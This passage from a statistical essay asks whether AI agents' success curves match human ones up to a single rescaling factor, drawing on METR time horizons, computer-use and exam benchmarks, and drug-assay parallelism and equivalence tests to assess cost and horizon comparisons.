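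Horizons varied even more than slopes. The best models of early 2025 had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes in software, mathematics and science questions, but their horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that required operating a computer by viewing the screen and clicking. People's horizons may well be shorter on these tasks too, but probably not by as much. People completed 72% of the tasks in OSWorld, the main computer-use benchmark in the comparison, where a typical task takes about two minutes. If human success falls with task length as slowly on OSWorld as on METR's suite, the human horizon on OSWorld is about 12 minutes, an eighth of the 98 minutes on METR's suite. On that rough estimate, c would still be five to twelve times smaller for computer use than for software, so a single rescaling could hold at most within each domain.

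Even a separate rescaling factor for each domain remains unproven. On LiveCodeBench and Mock AIME, a mathematics contest, the performance curves of weak and strong models have similar slopes, as they do on METR's suite. But METR did not compare these slopes with human ones.

The benchmarks with an assumed slope provide no support for a single rescaling, because giving every model a slope of 0.6 guarantees that any two models' curves differ by one. METR's list of future work includes getting success rates for individual tasks on OSWorld, WebArena, MATH and RLBench. Assuming a slope can also distort the horizons. When METR tried it on LiveCodeBench, where the measured slope is much steeper than 0.6, the horizon estimated from o4-mini's high overall score was much longer than the detailed scores supported.

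### Ordinary jobs

Outside software, AI success can depend much less on task length. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, had 41 AI models attempt examples of more than 6,000 text-based tasks from the US government's catalogue of occupations. Workers with relevant experience estimated how long each task takes and judged whether a manager would accept the AI's answer without edits. The log-odds of acceptance fell by 0.27 for each tenfold increase in task length, compared with 1.08 when Mertens and colleagues applied the same method to METR's data.

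Mertens and colleagues find a slope of 0.08 per doubling of task length, a third of METR's cut-off for a meaningful time horizon. The steepest slope among the 22 job families is only 0.12, for personal care. In about half of the families, including law and most health work, the slope is statistically indistinguishable from zero. They conclude that the relationship is "not portable across labor market domains".

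Errors in the workers' time estimates would flatten the slope, but Mertens and colleagues calculate that the typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole gap. A more likely cause is that the tasks differ in kind. Many of METR's tasks have one correct result, while a memo or a lesson plan can be acceptable in many ways. The format may matter too, since each model received all the information it needed in one prompt and had to answer in at most 700 words. A real two-day task often includes finding that information, and an agent could fail there.

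When a slope is this shallow, a rescaling factor makes a small difference in success rate look large. Raising the success rate from 60% to 70% adds 0.44 to the log-odds, and dividing that by the slope of 0.27 gives 1.6 powers of ten. One model can therefore have a horizon 40 times as long as another's while succeeding at only ten more tasks in every hundred. This is why Mertens and colleagues prefer to measure progress by the change in success rates.

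### Computer use

XLANG Lab's *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026) replaced OSWorld's short tasks with 108 long ones, such as assembling an expense claim from emails, bank records and an earlier report. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. XLANG Lab sorted the tasks by human time and by the average score of five AI models, with partial credit for unfinished work. A task counted as easy for people if it took them under 30 minutes and hard if it took over two hours. It counted as easy for agents if their average score was above 0.7 and hard if it was below 0.3.

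| Difficulty for people | Easy for agents | Hard for agents |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 11.1% | 44.4% |
| Medium | not stated | 57.4% |
| Hard | not stated | 76.3% |

Of the tasks that are hard for people, 76.3% are also hard for agents, but only 11.1% of the tasks that are easy for people are easy for agents. This contrast is weaker evidence than it first appears for a difference in how people and agents rank tasks by difficulty, because these agents did poorly overall. The best of them fully completed about a fifth of the tasks. If agents found every task harder than people do but ranked them in exactly the same order, few tasks would be easy for agents, and the second figure could still be as low as 11.1%.

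Better evidence comes from tasks that moved in opposite directions. If the comparison covers all 108 tasks, the percentages fit only one split: 9 easy, 61 medium and 38 hard for people. Four of the nine human-easy tasks were hard for agents, while nine of the 38 human-hard tasks were not. Therefore, of the 342 possible pairs of one human-easy and one human-hard task, at least 36, or about a tenth, were in the opposite order for agents. That share is imprecise because only nine tasks were easy for people, and the 11.1% figure represents just one of them.

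The reversals have an understandable cause. In one task, a pop-up window keeps moving. A person closes it without thinking, but an agent that works from occasional screenshots clicks where the window used to be. Tasks that involve checking an edited image or video cause similar trouble. XLANG Lab also found that agents' step counts rose more regularly with human time than their failures did. Human time may therefore predict how many steps an agent takes better than whether it succeeds.

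### Tasks of the same length

Even within METR's suite, human time leaves much of a task's difficulty for AI unexplained. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, refitted METR's results with a model in which a task's difficulty is the average for tasks that take humans equally long, plus a random term for the individual task. In the fitted model, a task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as hard for AI as an average task that takes humans 4.7 times as long.

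If the random terms are normally distributed, this scatter implies how often two tasks change places. Let one task take people r times as long as another. The probability that the shorter one is nevertheless harder for AI is

Φ(−ln r / (√2 × ln 4.7)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. That comes to 38% when one task is twice as long as the other, 15% when it is ten times as long and 2% when it is a hundred times as long. So people and AI agree about which of two tasks is harder when one takes minutes and the other takes days, but not reliably when one takes an hour and the other two.

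Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, estimated the difficulty of METR's original 170 tasks from AI results alone. Difficulty closely followed the logarithm of human time, with an R² of 0.81, meaning that 81% of the variation in one goes with variation in the other. This finding and Moss's can both be true, because R² depends on the range of task lengths. If task lengths were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from one second to 30 hours, Moss's scatter would give an R² of about 0.82, but for tasks between one and eight hours it would give only 0.13. The close fit in *BRIDGE* comes mostly from the wide range of lengths, so it helps little with a customer's question about two jobs that each take an afternoon.

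Moss also argued that this scatter makes METR's 80% horizons about ten times too long. METR had estimated 15 minutes for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Moss's model gave 21 minutes for a task of average difficulty for its length, but 0.8 minutes for a task drawn at random. The second figure is lower because, at high success rates, unusually hard tasks lower the average success rate by more than unusually easy ones raise it.

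That conclusion did not hold up well. Thomas Kwa of METR replied that METR's logistic fit includes both hard and easy tasks at each length, so it already comes close to the random-task definition. Moss accepted that it was wrong to describe METR's horizon as one for average tasks. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model and found 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's, rather than a tenth as long. One reason may be that Moss treated guessed task lengths like measured ones. The statistician had heard that only about 60% of such guesses were within a factor of three of the measured time. Bad guesses add to the apparent scatter, so the true figure is probably below 4.7. It would have to be far lower for tasks of similar length to fall in the same order of difficulty for people and AI.

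### Exam questions

Exams offer a more direct comparison, because students' failure rates measure human difficulty without reference to time. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, used 4,183 questions from a US medical licensing exam, a Cambridge English reading test and the two halves of the SAT, the American college admission test. They asked more than 20 AI models to predict how hard students would find each question. The predictions' rank correlation with the students' results averaged 0.28, ranging from 0.13 on the medical exam to 0.41 on SAT mathematics. The researchers also estimated each question's difficulty for AI from the models' own right and wrong answers, and this matched the students' results even less well. The models' predictions matched one another more closely than they matched the students' results.

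Results from other comparisons vary widely. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) reports little or no positive correlation between difficulty for AI and human measures of difficulty on most of its datasets. In competition mathematics, *RIDE* (2025) found a rank correlation of −0.52 between human difficulty ratings and AI models' accuracy, meaning the models tended to fail more often on problems rated harder. *HUME* (2025) compared human and AI scores on tasks such as judging how similar two sentences are, across 19 combinations of task and language, and found a correlation of 0.52. If scores are roughly normally distributed, this correlation means that human and AI scores rank about three in ten pairs of combinations in opposite orders.

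Agreement was highest on a small set of programming exam problems, for which *From Evaluated Models to Evaluation Aids* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.87 between AI and student pass rates. The order of difficulty was similar for both, but the gap between their pass rates varied. AI was far ahead on several medium-hard problems, perhaps because students who had the right idea still lost time writing and debugging the code.

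Some of the low correlations are weaker evidence against a single rescaling than they appear. Exam questions cover a much narrower range of difficulty than METR's tasks, which by itself lowers a correlation. Strong models also answer most questions correctly, so their few errors provide little information about how the other questions rank in difficulty. For questions that both people and AI can answer, effort may be more informative than failure. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) compared the number of tokens models used on each puzzle with the time people took. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the two were clearly related even after adjusting for puzzle length. But a correlation in effort doesn't show that the ratio of tokens to minutes is the same for every puzzle.

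### Learning unfamiliar games

In *Learn2Play Bench*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) compared how people and agents improve with practice. They wrote 20 text games whose rules players must discover by trial and error. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion, but working hard doesn't. Between 21 and 30 students tried each game, and everyone was scored over five attempts at ordinary games and ten at difficult ones. The resulting curves resemble budget curves, with attempts in place of money.

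| | Best score | Average score | Gain from early to late attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best student on each game | 84.3 | 53.5 | 21.6 |
| Average of the top five students | 75.1 | 47.1 | 17.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80.1 | 61.0 | 23.0 |

The best students reached a higher peak than Opus 5.5 but had a lower average. If half of each gain falls on either side of the average, the best students rose from about 43 in their early attempts to 64 in their late ones, while Opus 5.5 rose from about 50 to 73. This suggests that Opus 5.5 was ahead both early and late, so the curves did not cross, unlike those in RE-Bench. The students reached higher peaks because they played more erratically. They varied their actions more between attempts, and after a bad attempt they set a new personal best on the next one 33% of the time, compared with 22% for agents. A single rescaling therefore remains possible for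 average scores, but Li, Qiu and colleagues did not test for one.

Results on individual games are harder to reconcile with a single rescaling. If one factor above 1 applied to every game and scores rose with practice, the agent would lead on all of them. Instead, the best students beat Opus 5.5 on Gemforge, where players look for combinations of ingredients, and on Grapevine. Opus 5.5 beat them on Redeye, which requires a long sequence of correct actions, and on Model Auditor, where agents wrote programs to work out the hidden rules. The agent's wins are more convincing than the students' because the comparison takes the best of more than 20 students on each game but averages the agent's score over its trials. Opus 5.5 might beat an ordinary student on every game, and then these results would no longer count against a single rescaling.

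### Results by benchmark

Nobody has systematically counted how many benchmarks satisfy the same-order condition or the stricter one. The table covers the main comparisons above. None of them shows that one factor fits people and agents task by task, and many lack the human data needed to test this.

| Benchmark | What researchers compared | Does one factor fit? |
|---|---|---|
| METR's own suite | Difficulty for AI and human time, task by task | Fails for individual tasks; the order agrees only when lengths are far apart |
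| LiveCodeBench and Mock AIME | AI success and estimated human time | Roughly fits between AI models; never tested against people |
| GPQA Diamond | AI success and experts' time | Appears to fail between AI models; never tested against people |
| OSWorld, WebArena, MATH and RLBench | Overall AI scores, with an assumed slope | Never tested |
| Video-MME | AI success and video length | Never tested; the slope is too shallow for a horizon |
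| SWE-Lancer | o1's success and the price of the job | Never tested; price did not predict success |
| Text-based job tasks (Mertens and colleagues) | Acceptance of AI answers and human time | Slopes differ between job families; never tested against people |
| *OSWORLD 2.0* | Human time and average AI score | Fails; at least a tenth of easy–hard pairs change order |
| Medical, English and SAT exams (Li, Chen and colleagues) | Difficulty for students and for AI | Fails; the orders agree only weakly |
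| Competition mathematics (*RIDE*) | Human ratings and AI accuracy | Fails; the orders agree only moderately |
| Programming exam (*From Evaluated Models to Evaluation Aids*) | Student and AI pass rates | The order nearly fits, but the gap is uneven |
| Learn2Play Bench (Li, Qiu and colleagues) | Scores over repeated attempts | Fails across games against the best students; never tested within a game |

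## How to test for a single rescaling

Drug laboratories already run a routine test for a single rescaling. A bioassay measures the strength of a vaccine or protein drug by its effect on animals or cells. The laboratory tries several doses of a standard preparation and of the batch under test, then compares the two dose–response curves. A batch that differs from the standard only in strength should act like a diluted or concentrated copy of it. USP's *Analysis of Biological Assays*, guidance from the US Pharmacopeia (USP), which sets quality standards for medicines, expresses this as

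F_T(z) = F_S(ρz),

where z is the dose, F_S and F_T are the responses to the standard and the test batch, and ρ is the batch's relative potency. This is s_A(x) = s_H(kx) in different letters. On a logarithmic dose axis the two curves have the same shape and lie log ρ apart, so laboratories call the check a parallelism test.

### What a laboratory may report

The laboratory first fits the two curves separately and checks whether their shapes match. If they do, it refits them with identical shapes and calculates the potency from the horizontal gap between them. If they don't, it reports the batch as "Fails Sample Suitability", with no potency. The usual formula for S-shaped curves has a floor, a ceiling, a steepness and a midpoint. The midpoint, called the EC50, is the dose that produces half the full effect, and it is the only one of the four that may differ between the curves.

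USP's *Design and Development of Biological Assays* advises against dividing one EC50 by the other when the separate curves have not passed a similarity test. The ratio of two 50% time horizons is the same kind of number, because METR fits each curve with its own slope and the ratio compares only the midpoints. A laboratory following this advice would not report that GPT-5 has 1.4 times the human horizon until the slopes had passed the test.

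USP also calls for evidence that both preparations contain the same active substance, because parallel curves are necessary for a meaningful potency but don't guarantee one. An agent and a human engineer have no active substance in common, so they would fail this condition however well their curves matched. The condition matters because doctors rely on the potency outside the laboratory, where the same substance should act the same way. Nothing comparable ensures that an agent's k on a benchmark carries over to a job. Parallel curves would therefore justify a single number only for that benchmark, over the range that researchers measured.

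### From difference tests to equivalence tests

Laboratories traditionally used a difference test, which takes equal slopes as its null hypothesis, and passed a batch unless the data gave significant evidence that the slopes differed. Callahan and Sajjadi (2003), in *Testing the Null Hypothesis for a Specified Difference*, argued that this was the wrong approach. Hauck, Capen and colleagues (2005), in *Assessing Parallelism Prior to Determining Relative Potency*, reported that the committee revising the US rules had unanimously reached the same view. The test could fail a good batch because a precise assay detected a trivial difference, or pass a faulty one because a noisy assay obscured a large difference. A laboratory could therefore raise its pass rate by taking fewer measurements.

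An equivalence test requires evidence that the curves are close enough to parallel, instead of presuming that they are. The laboratory chooses a measure of the difference in shape, such as the ratio of the slopes, and sets limits beyond which the difference would matter. It then calculates a 90% confidence interval for the ratio and declares the curves parallel only if the whole interval lies within the limits. This is the same as running two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one against each limit, so curves whose true ratio is outside the limits pass at most 5% of the time. More data makes a batch whose true ratio is within the limits more likely to pass. *Exact Power and Sample Size Calculations for the Two One-Sided Tests* points out that a difference test and an equivalence test can both reject their null hypotheses or both fail to. A very large study could show that two slopes differ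 but are close enough to count as parallel, while a small study may not show either that they differ or that they are close enough.

The result then depends heavily on the limits. *Development of an In Vitro Test Method to Replace an Animal-Based Potency Test*, a study of the vaccine ingredient pertactin, gives provisional limits of 0.67 to 1.50 for the ratio of slopes and 0.50 to 2.00 for the ratio of ceilings. *The First WHO International Standard for Adalimumab*, a study of an antibody drug, derived its limits from the data. Laboratories received the same material under two different codes, and the analysts took the 95th percentile of the differences between the two resulting curves. For the slopes, the limit was a ratio of 1.38.

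A similar exercise for agents would split the human participants at random into two groups and measure how much their slopes differ. USP warns that a noisy assay produces wide limits, which make the test easier to pass. Limits based on consequences avoid this problem, and USP recommends them more strongly in a proposed revision of its guidance, with consequences measured by the effect on potency.

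For logistic length curves, that effect is easy to calculate. Between 80% and 20% reliability, the rescaling factor c changes by a factor of

16^(1/β_H − 1/β_A).

With METR's human slope of 0.55, the agent's slope must be between 0.88 and 1.16 times the human slope to keep c from changing by more than a factor of two over that range. The vaccine limits would be far too loose, because at their upper limit of 1.5 times the human slope, c would change more than fivefold. Length curves are so shallow that a modest difference in slope changes the horizons a lot.

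### Testing length curves

For logistic curves, an analyst can fit the attempts by people and by an agent together:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = a + dA − (β + gA) ln t,

where A is 1 for the agent and 0 for a person. The null hypothesis is that g, the difference between the slopes, is zero. If it is, the curves differ by a single rescaling with ln c = d/β. USP suggests the same extra term for assays with a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether an animal survives. The data must include failures as well as successes, from both workers, over a wide range of task lengths.

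The textbook likelihood-ratio test fits this model with and without g and doubles the difference in log-likelihood. A result above 3.84 rejects equal slopes at the 5% level if all the attempts are independent. This condition often fails in bioassays because animals from one litter tend to respond alike. Similarly, METR's runs of an agent on the same task agree with one another far more often than independent runs would.

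If any two runs of the same task have a correlation of 0.7, eight runs contain about as much information as 1.4 independent runs (8/(1 + 7 × 0.7)). Suppose an analyst treated the eight runs as independent when comparing an agent's slope with a known human slope. If the two slopes were equal, the analyst would wrongly conclude that they differ 42% of the time instead of 5%.

Resampling whole tasks deals with the problem. METR draws families of related tasks at random with replacement, then tasks within each family, then attempts at each task, and refits the curve each time. A few tasks can shift the estimate a lot. When METR left out the 34 public tasks, the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 fell by 40%, from 12 hours to 7 hours and 11 minutes, mostly because the model had done very well on a few public research tasks.

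To get an interval for the ratio of two slopes, the analyst repeatedly resamples the tasks, using the same draw for both workers, and records the ratio each time. The middle 95% of the ratios is the interval for a difference test, and the middle 90% is the interval for an equivalence test. METR's published intervals can't be combined into an interval for the ratio because METR resamples separately for each AI model.

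For Weibull curves the null hypothesis is that κ is the same for both workers. Survival analysis has a standard name for this assumption. An accelerated failure time model supposes that a treatment stretches or compresses everyone's survival time by one factor, which is a single rescaling by definition. Taking logarithms twice turns the Weibull curve into a straight line:

ln(−ln p) = κ ln t − κ ln τ.

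Equal values of κ give parallel lines. Ordinary software for these models requires the time of each failure, but METR's data include only the length of each task and whether the attempt succeeded. The analyst can instead fit a regression for yes-or-no outcomes that uses ln(−ln p) in place of the log-odds, again with an extra slope term for the agent and resampling by task. A rejection would show that the pooled curves differ in shape, as Hamilton's estimates suggest, but not why, since Zhao proved that many different patterns of risk within a task produce the same curve.

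### How many tasks a test needs

Excluding tasks that take people only seconds, METR's enlarged suite has 162 tasks, and typically about four people attempted each. Suppose a study has 160 tasks, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from one minute to 16 hours, with four human attempts and eight agent runs at each. Assume that the 50% horizons are 98 minutes for people and 137 minutes for the agent, as METR found for GPT-5, and that results on the same task correlate at 0.3 between two people and 0.7 between two agent runs. Both correlations are guesses, though METR's runs are consistent enough to make the second plausible.

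The variance of a fitted slope is then roughly

D / Σ p(1 − p)(ln t − m)²,

where the sum covers all attempts, m is the average of ln t weighted by p(1 − p), and D is 1 + (n − 1)r for n attempts per task with correlation r. Attempts help most when the outcome is in doubt and the task is much longer or shorter than average.

The table gives approximate results for this study and three variations. The difference test uses the 5% level, with the true slopes set to METR's figures of 0.55 for people and 0.84 for GPT-5. The equivalence test uses the vaccine limits of 0.67 to 1.50, with both true slopes set to 0.55.

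| Tasks | Human attempts per task | Chance of detecting the difference | Chance of showing equivalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 104 | 4 | 42% | 0% |
| 160 | 4 | 59% | 21% |
| 160 | 8 | 63% | 27% |
| 320 | 4 | 87% | 71% |

With 160 tasks, the difference test misses a gap as large as the one between people and GPT-5 about two times in five. An analyst who took the non-significant result as evidence of parallel curves would report a single value of c, when c actually changes almost sixfold between 80% and 20% reliability. The equivalence test avoids this error but is usually inconclusive. Even if the estimated slopes were exactly equal, the 90% interval for their ratio would run from 0.71 to 1.42, barely within the equivalence limits.

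Adding tasks helps much more than adding attempts at the same tasks, because a second person's attempt at a task provides some of the same information as the first. Doubling the number of human attempts by adding tasks raises the chance of showing equivalence from 21% to 71%, while doubling it on the existing tasks raises it only to 27%. Under the tighter limits, which allow c to double or halve at most, a study would need over 3,000 tasks for an 80% chance of showing equivalence. Treating every attempt as independent would overstate the power of the 160-task study, giving it a 97% chance of detecting the difference and a 93% chance of showing equivalence.

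These figures are too favorable for METR's suite. Fithian counts only 79 families among its 228 tasks, and tasks in the same family resemble one another. For 29% of the tasks, the human time is an expert's estimate, because there were too few valid successes or no usable measurements.

The best-known analyses of these data do not formally test people against agents. METR's modelling note and Fithian's paper compare AI systems with one another, and Hamilton's gap in κ comes from separate fits to people and to each model. The first row of the table shows roughly what a test on METR's original suite could achieve, since 104 of its 170 tasks take people a minute or more. On the same assumptions, the ratio of GPT-5's slope to the human slope is 1.5, with a 95% interval from about 0.95 to 2.4, so the data would be compatible with both equal slopes and a very large difference. Treating the attempts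 as independent would narrow the interval to 1.2–2.0 and make the difference look established. Testing many agents on the same tasks would not remove the uncertainty, because each comparison would reuse the same human curve.

The lesson about difference tests also applies to METR's finding that one common slope for all AI models predicts best. METR suggests that estimating a separate slope for each model adds noise that outweighs the benefit. But a common slope would also predict best if the models' slopes differed moderately and each were hard to measure. A common slope is a sensible choice for prediction, but establishing that any two models differ by a single rescaling would require an equivalence test.

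### Testing budget curves

A study that records scores at several budgets allows a direct check. For each score that both workers reached, find what the person and the agent had spent to reach it, and plot the agent's cost against the person's with both axes logarithmic. Under a single rescaling,

log x_A = log x_H − log k,

so the points lie on a line with a slope of exactly one, at a distance log k below the diagonal. If the slope is b instead, the cost ratio changes by a factor of R^(b − 1) whenever the human cost grows by a factor of R. Someone willing to accept a twofold change in the ratio over a hundredfold range of human cost needs b to lie between 0.85 and 1.15.

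In METR's NanoGPT study, people would have needed about $300, $3,300 and $3,600 to match what Claude Opus 4.8 achieved with $120, $3,300 and $10,000 respectively. On a log-log plot of agent cost against human cost, the slope is 1.4 between the first two points and nearly 13 between the last two. With only one run per model, the exact slopes are unreliable, but the line clearly bends upwards as the agent approaches its plateau.

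Errors in the human costs, on the horizontal axis, pull the slope of an ordinary regression line through such points towards zero. Neighbouring points also come from the same few runs, so the line looks more certain than it is. The analyst should use a fitting method that allows for errors on both axes, and estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole runs by people and agents and rebuilding both curves each time.

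The plot also leaves out every score that only one worker reached. In the apple-picking example, where the agent can find only half the apples, the slope is 1.25 between scores of 0.1 and 0.4 but 3.2 between 0.4 and 0.49. Researchers who stopped at 0.4 would have to distinguish a slope of 1.25 from 1 with noisy data, and would have no points above the agent's ceiling. They should report the highest score each worker reached alongside the slope.

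Other tests compare the curves directly, without assuming a formula for their shape. They generally slide one curve along the logarithmic axis until it lies as close as possible to the other, then check whether the remaining gap is larger than noise would produce. Härdle and Marron (1990), in *Semiparametric Comparison of Regression Curves*, studied curves related by a simple transformation of this kind. Children's growth curves are an example, because they may share a shape but differ in timing and height. According to Dette and Neumeyer, the method is for data in which both curves are observed at the same points. People and agents would then need the same budgets, and if the agent were a hundred times cheaper, few of those budgets would give them similar scores.

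Collier and Dalalyan (2011), in *Curve registration by nonparametric goodness-of-fit testing*, break each curve into waves of different frequencies. Shifting a curve sideways changes each wave's phase in proportion to its frequency but doesn't change its amplitude. They find the shift that makes the two sets of waves agree best, and their test statistic adds up the remaining differences. If one curve is a shifted copy of the other, the statistic follows a chi-squared distribution in large samples, which gives the threshold for rejecting a pure shift.

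This test is poorly suited to budget curves for two reasons. It treats each curve as repeating from end to end, as a heartbeat does, but a budget curve starts low and finishes high. Its null hypothesis also allows a constant vertical gap between the curves, which a single rescaling does not, so an agent that scored ten points less than people at every budget could pass.

*Identifying shifts between two regression curves* (Dette, Dhar and Wu, 2019) describes a newer method, which compares the places where two curves are equally steep. If one curve is a shifted copy of the other, the distance between those places is the same at every steepness. The paper provides a formal test of this and a plot whose points gather around zero if the curves differ only by a shift. The method allows errors that depend on one another, as successive scores in one run do. However, it requires curves that bend in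 only one direction. A budget curve on a logarithmic axis is often S-shaped, so the test would apply only to the part where returns are falling. The test also allows a vertical offset between the curves, and it relies on estimates of steepness, which is much harder to estimate than height. The paper's examples use 100 observations per curve, far more than the handful of budgets in most agent studies.

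All of these tests look for a difference, so a small or noisy study will tend not to reject a single rescaling, even when it is wrong. *Comparing regression curves* (Bastian, Dette and colleagues, 2023) offers an equivalence test that measures the area between two curves. To adapt it, an analyst could shift the agent's curve by the estimated log k, measure the remaining area between the curves, and accept a single rescaling only if that area is reliably below a limit set in advance. The analyst would have to re-estimate k in each resample, because choosing the best shift makes any two curves look more alike than they are.

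The choice of test may matter less than the amount of data. Fleetwood, Bursa and Yellowlees (2015), in *Parallelism in Practice*, simulated drug assays to compare an equivalence test with two difference tests, the F-test and the chi-squared test. The equivalence and chi-squared tests did better than the F-test on average, except when results varied considerably between assays. No method was best in every situation.

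### Testing single tasks

Exam designers have a test for questions that are unusually hard for one group. They call the problem differential item functioning, which means that people of equal overall ability have different chances on a particular question depending on which group they belong to. For one task, with people and agents as the two groups, a simple version is

ln(p/(1 − p)) = a + b × ability + g × group.

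The null hypothesis is that g is zero. The test estimates ability from the other tasks, so an advantage that agents have on every task counts as ability and leaves g at zero. This null is suitable because a single rescaling predicts a uniform advantage if difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of task length. An extra term for ability multiplied by group can detect a task that separates strong from weak workers better in one group than in the other.

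METR has far too little human data for this. With four attempts and a 50% chance of success, the standard error of a task's log-odds is 1. On the human curve, which has a slope of 0.55, a difference of that size corresponds to one task taking six times as long as another. There are more agent runs, but repeated runs of one model are not separate examinees, so the number of different models matters more. Testing all 228 tasks at the 5% level would also flag about 11 by chance.

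The method also depends on the other tasks being fair measures of ability. If half of a benchmark favoured agents and half favoured people, the analysis could find two sets of biased tasks but couldn't show which set was the normal one. An easier first step is to estimate how much the differences vary across all the tasks. Moss's model already gives each task its own difficulty for AI. A joint model would add a difficulty for people and estimate how closely the two agree.

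### Errors that imitate a difference in shape

Noise in the task lengths flattens length curves. METR estimates that 80% of individual human times are within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four. If tasks are spread evenly between one minute and 16 hours, errors as large as those in the expert estimates would make a slope roughly 22% too shallow. Averaging the times of four successful people would reduce this error to about 4%.

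When agents and people attempt the same tasks, much of this flattening cancels out of the ratio of slopes. It does not cancel if people attempt only tasks with measured times while agents also attempt tasks with estimated times. If 29% of the agents' tasks had estimated lengths, the agents' slope would be about 6% too shallow relative to the human slope, which is nearly half of the difference that the tighter limits allow. The remedy is to fit both curves to the same tasks.

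METR also tried to remove the noise using SIMEX, which adds increasing amounts of artificial noise to the task lengths, records how the horizons change, and extrapolates back to zero noise. For Claude Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 7 hours and 38 minutes, while the 80% horizon rose slightly to 1 hour and 16 minutes. Based on these figures, the slope rose from about 0.6 to 0.77. Noise may therefore partly explain why the model's slope seemed to match the human slope of 0.55, although the same correction would probably steepen the human curve too. METR stresses that the correction is very uncertain.

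Occasional failures at trivial tasks can decide a likelihood-ratio test. If a fitted curve predicts 99.9% success, one failure lowers the log-likelihood by 6.9, and a difference of only 1.92 is enough to reject equal slopes. METR tried capping the predicted success rate at 99.5%, a figure suggested by research on how often people fail at trivial tasks. A comparison of people and agents should use a separate cap for each.

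Estimating a ceiling requires data close to it. The US Pharmacopeia (USP) recommends at least one dose, and preferably two, near each end of an S-shaped curve. Human performance curves rarely get close to the ceiling, because few studies can pay experts to keep working until they stop improving.

Curves that overlap too little cause a different problem. If an agent has a horizon of four minutes and people have one of 98 minutes, the two slopes are estimated mostly from different tasks, and a peculiarity of the short tasks will look like a peculiarity of the agent. Researchers can add easier or harder tasks, or extend the budgets until the agent and the people have reached the same scores. Laboratories can make a similar correction when a batch is too strong or weak for the measured range, by changing its dilution and repeating the assay.

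The choice of curve can even reverse the meaning of equal slopes. Fithian kept one slope for all 26 AI systems but replaced the logarithm of task length with a flexible function f that rises or stays level as tasks get longer:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = a_j − β f(ln t).

Here a_j is the ability of system j, and f converts human time into difficulty for AI. This model predicted results on unseen task families better than METR's common-slope logistic curve on all 12 of Fithian's measures. METR had also tried flexible curves but saw no gain, which Fithian attributes to fitting a separate curve for each AI system.

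In Fithian's model, the AI systems have equal slopes and differ only in ability, yet their length curves do not differ by a single rescaling. A fixed gap in ability corresponds to a fixed ratio of task lengths only where f is straight, and f is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Two systems could therefore pass a test of equal slopes in the logistic model only because that model forces f to be straight. It is sounder to test first whether people and agents have the same β with a shared f, and then check whether f is close enough to straight over the task lengths that matter.

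METR's fitted human curve has an 80% horizon of about 8 minutes, which falls in the flat stretch. A small error in human success rates there would shift the horizon a lot, so c at 80% is unreliable even if the slopes match. For the strongest AI systems, Fithian's curves and METR's nearly coincide, so tests on tasks longer than half an hour are safer.

METR's published horizons also follow Fithian's ability estimates almost perfectly on a logarithmic scale (R² = 0.996), and more closely than they follow the horizons from Fithian's better-fitting model. The published horizons may therefore rank AI systems by ability very well, even where a system with ten times another's horizon does not succeed equally often on tasks ten times as long.

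## What happens to cost ratios

If agent and human performance curves don't differ by a single rescaling, the cost ratio depends on the target score and on which costs the analyst counts, so two people can get very different ratios from the same organisation's data. This happened with a chart that METR published alongside its evaluation of GPT-5.

### Hourly costs on METR's chart

The chart plots the 50% time horizon each agent reaches against the most it may spend on a task, with both axes logarithmic. As in Greenblatt's hypothetical version of this plot, the human line is straight by construction, and if a single rescaling related an agent to people, the agent's line would be parallel and further left. With k = 10 and a person who costs $120 an hour, the agent would cost $12 for each hour of human work, whatever the task's length.

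The agents' actual curves climb steeply and then flatten. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), Ord estimated how far they depart from a constant rate. Ord calculated an agent's hourly cost by dividing the budget at which it reaches a given 50% horizon by that horizon. The horizon is measured in hours of human work, regardless of how long the agent takes.

On the chart, every line of constant hourly cost is parallel to the human line, and lines further left represent cheaper rates. Ord uses "sweet spot" for the point where an agent's curve touches the cheapest line it reaches. Spending 1% more extends the horizon by more than 1% before this point and by less than 1% after it. The "saturation point" marks the start of the plateau, where the slope has fallen to a tenth of its value at the sweet spot, so spending 10% more extends the horizon by only 1%.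 Ord admits that the tenth is arbitrary, but the end of the curve would be a worse choice because METR ran some agents much further into the plateau than others.

At their sweet spots, the cheapest agents were xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at $0.40 an hour, and the most expensive was OpenAI's o3, at $40 an hour. A person cost $120 an hour. All the agents looked much more expensive towards the end of their curves.

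| Model | Lower hourly cost | Higher hourly cost | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | $0.40 (sweet spot) | $13 (start of plateau) | 0.003 to 0.11 |
| GPT-5 | $13 (45-minute tasks) | $120 (two-hour tasks) | 0.11 to 1 |
| o3 | $40 (sweet spot) | $350 (1.5-hour tasks) | 0.33 to 2.9 |

GPT-5's hourly costs imply that a 45-minute horizon needs a budget of about $10 and a two-hour horizon about $240, which is about 25 times the money for tasks less than three times as long. Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs, both at the sweet spot and at saturation. Ord considered this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially and that practical use of agents will fall increasingly far behind METR's trend.

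### What successful runs cost

A 2026 reply to Ord used METR's public run data to reach the opposite conclusion. It multiplied the tokens in each run by the model's market price and divided by the human cost of the same task. For each model, it then found the median ratio among completed tasks that were 0.79 to 1.29 times as long as the model's 50% horizon. For current leading models the median was about 3%, and it had not risen as horizons grew from minutes to hours.

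The reply also compared the short and long tasks that each model completed. The cost ratio fell as tasks got longer, whereas it would have risen if long tasks were disproportionately expensive.

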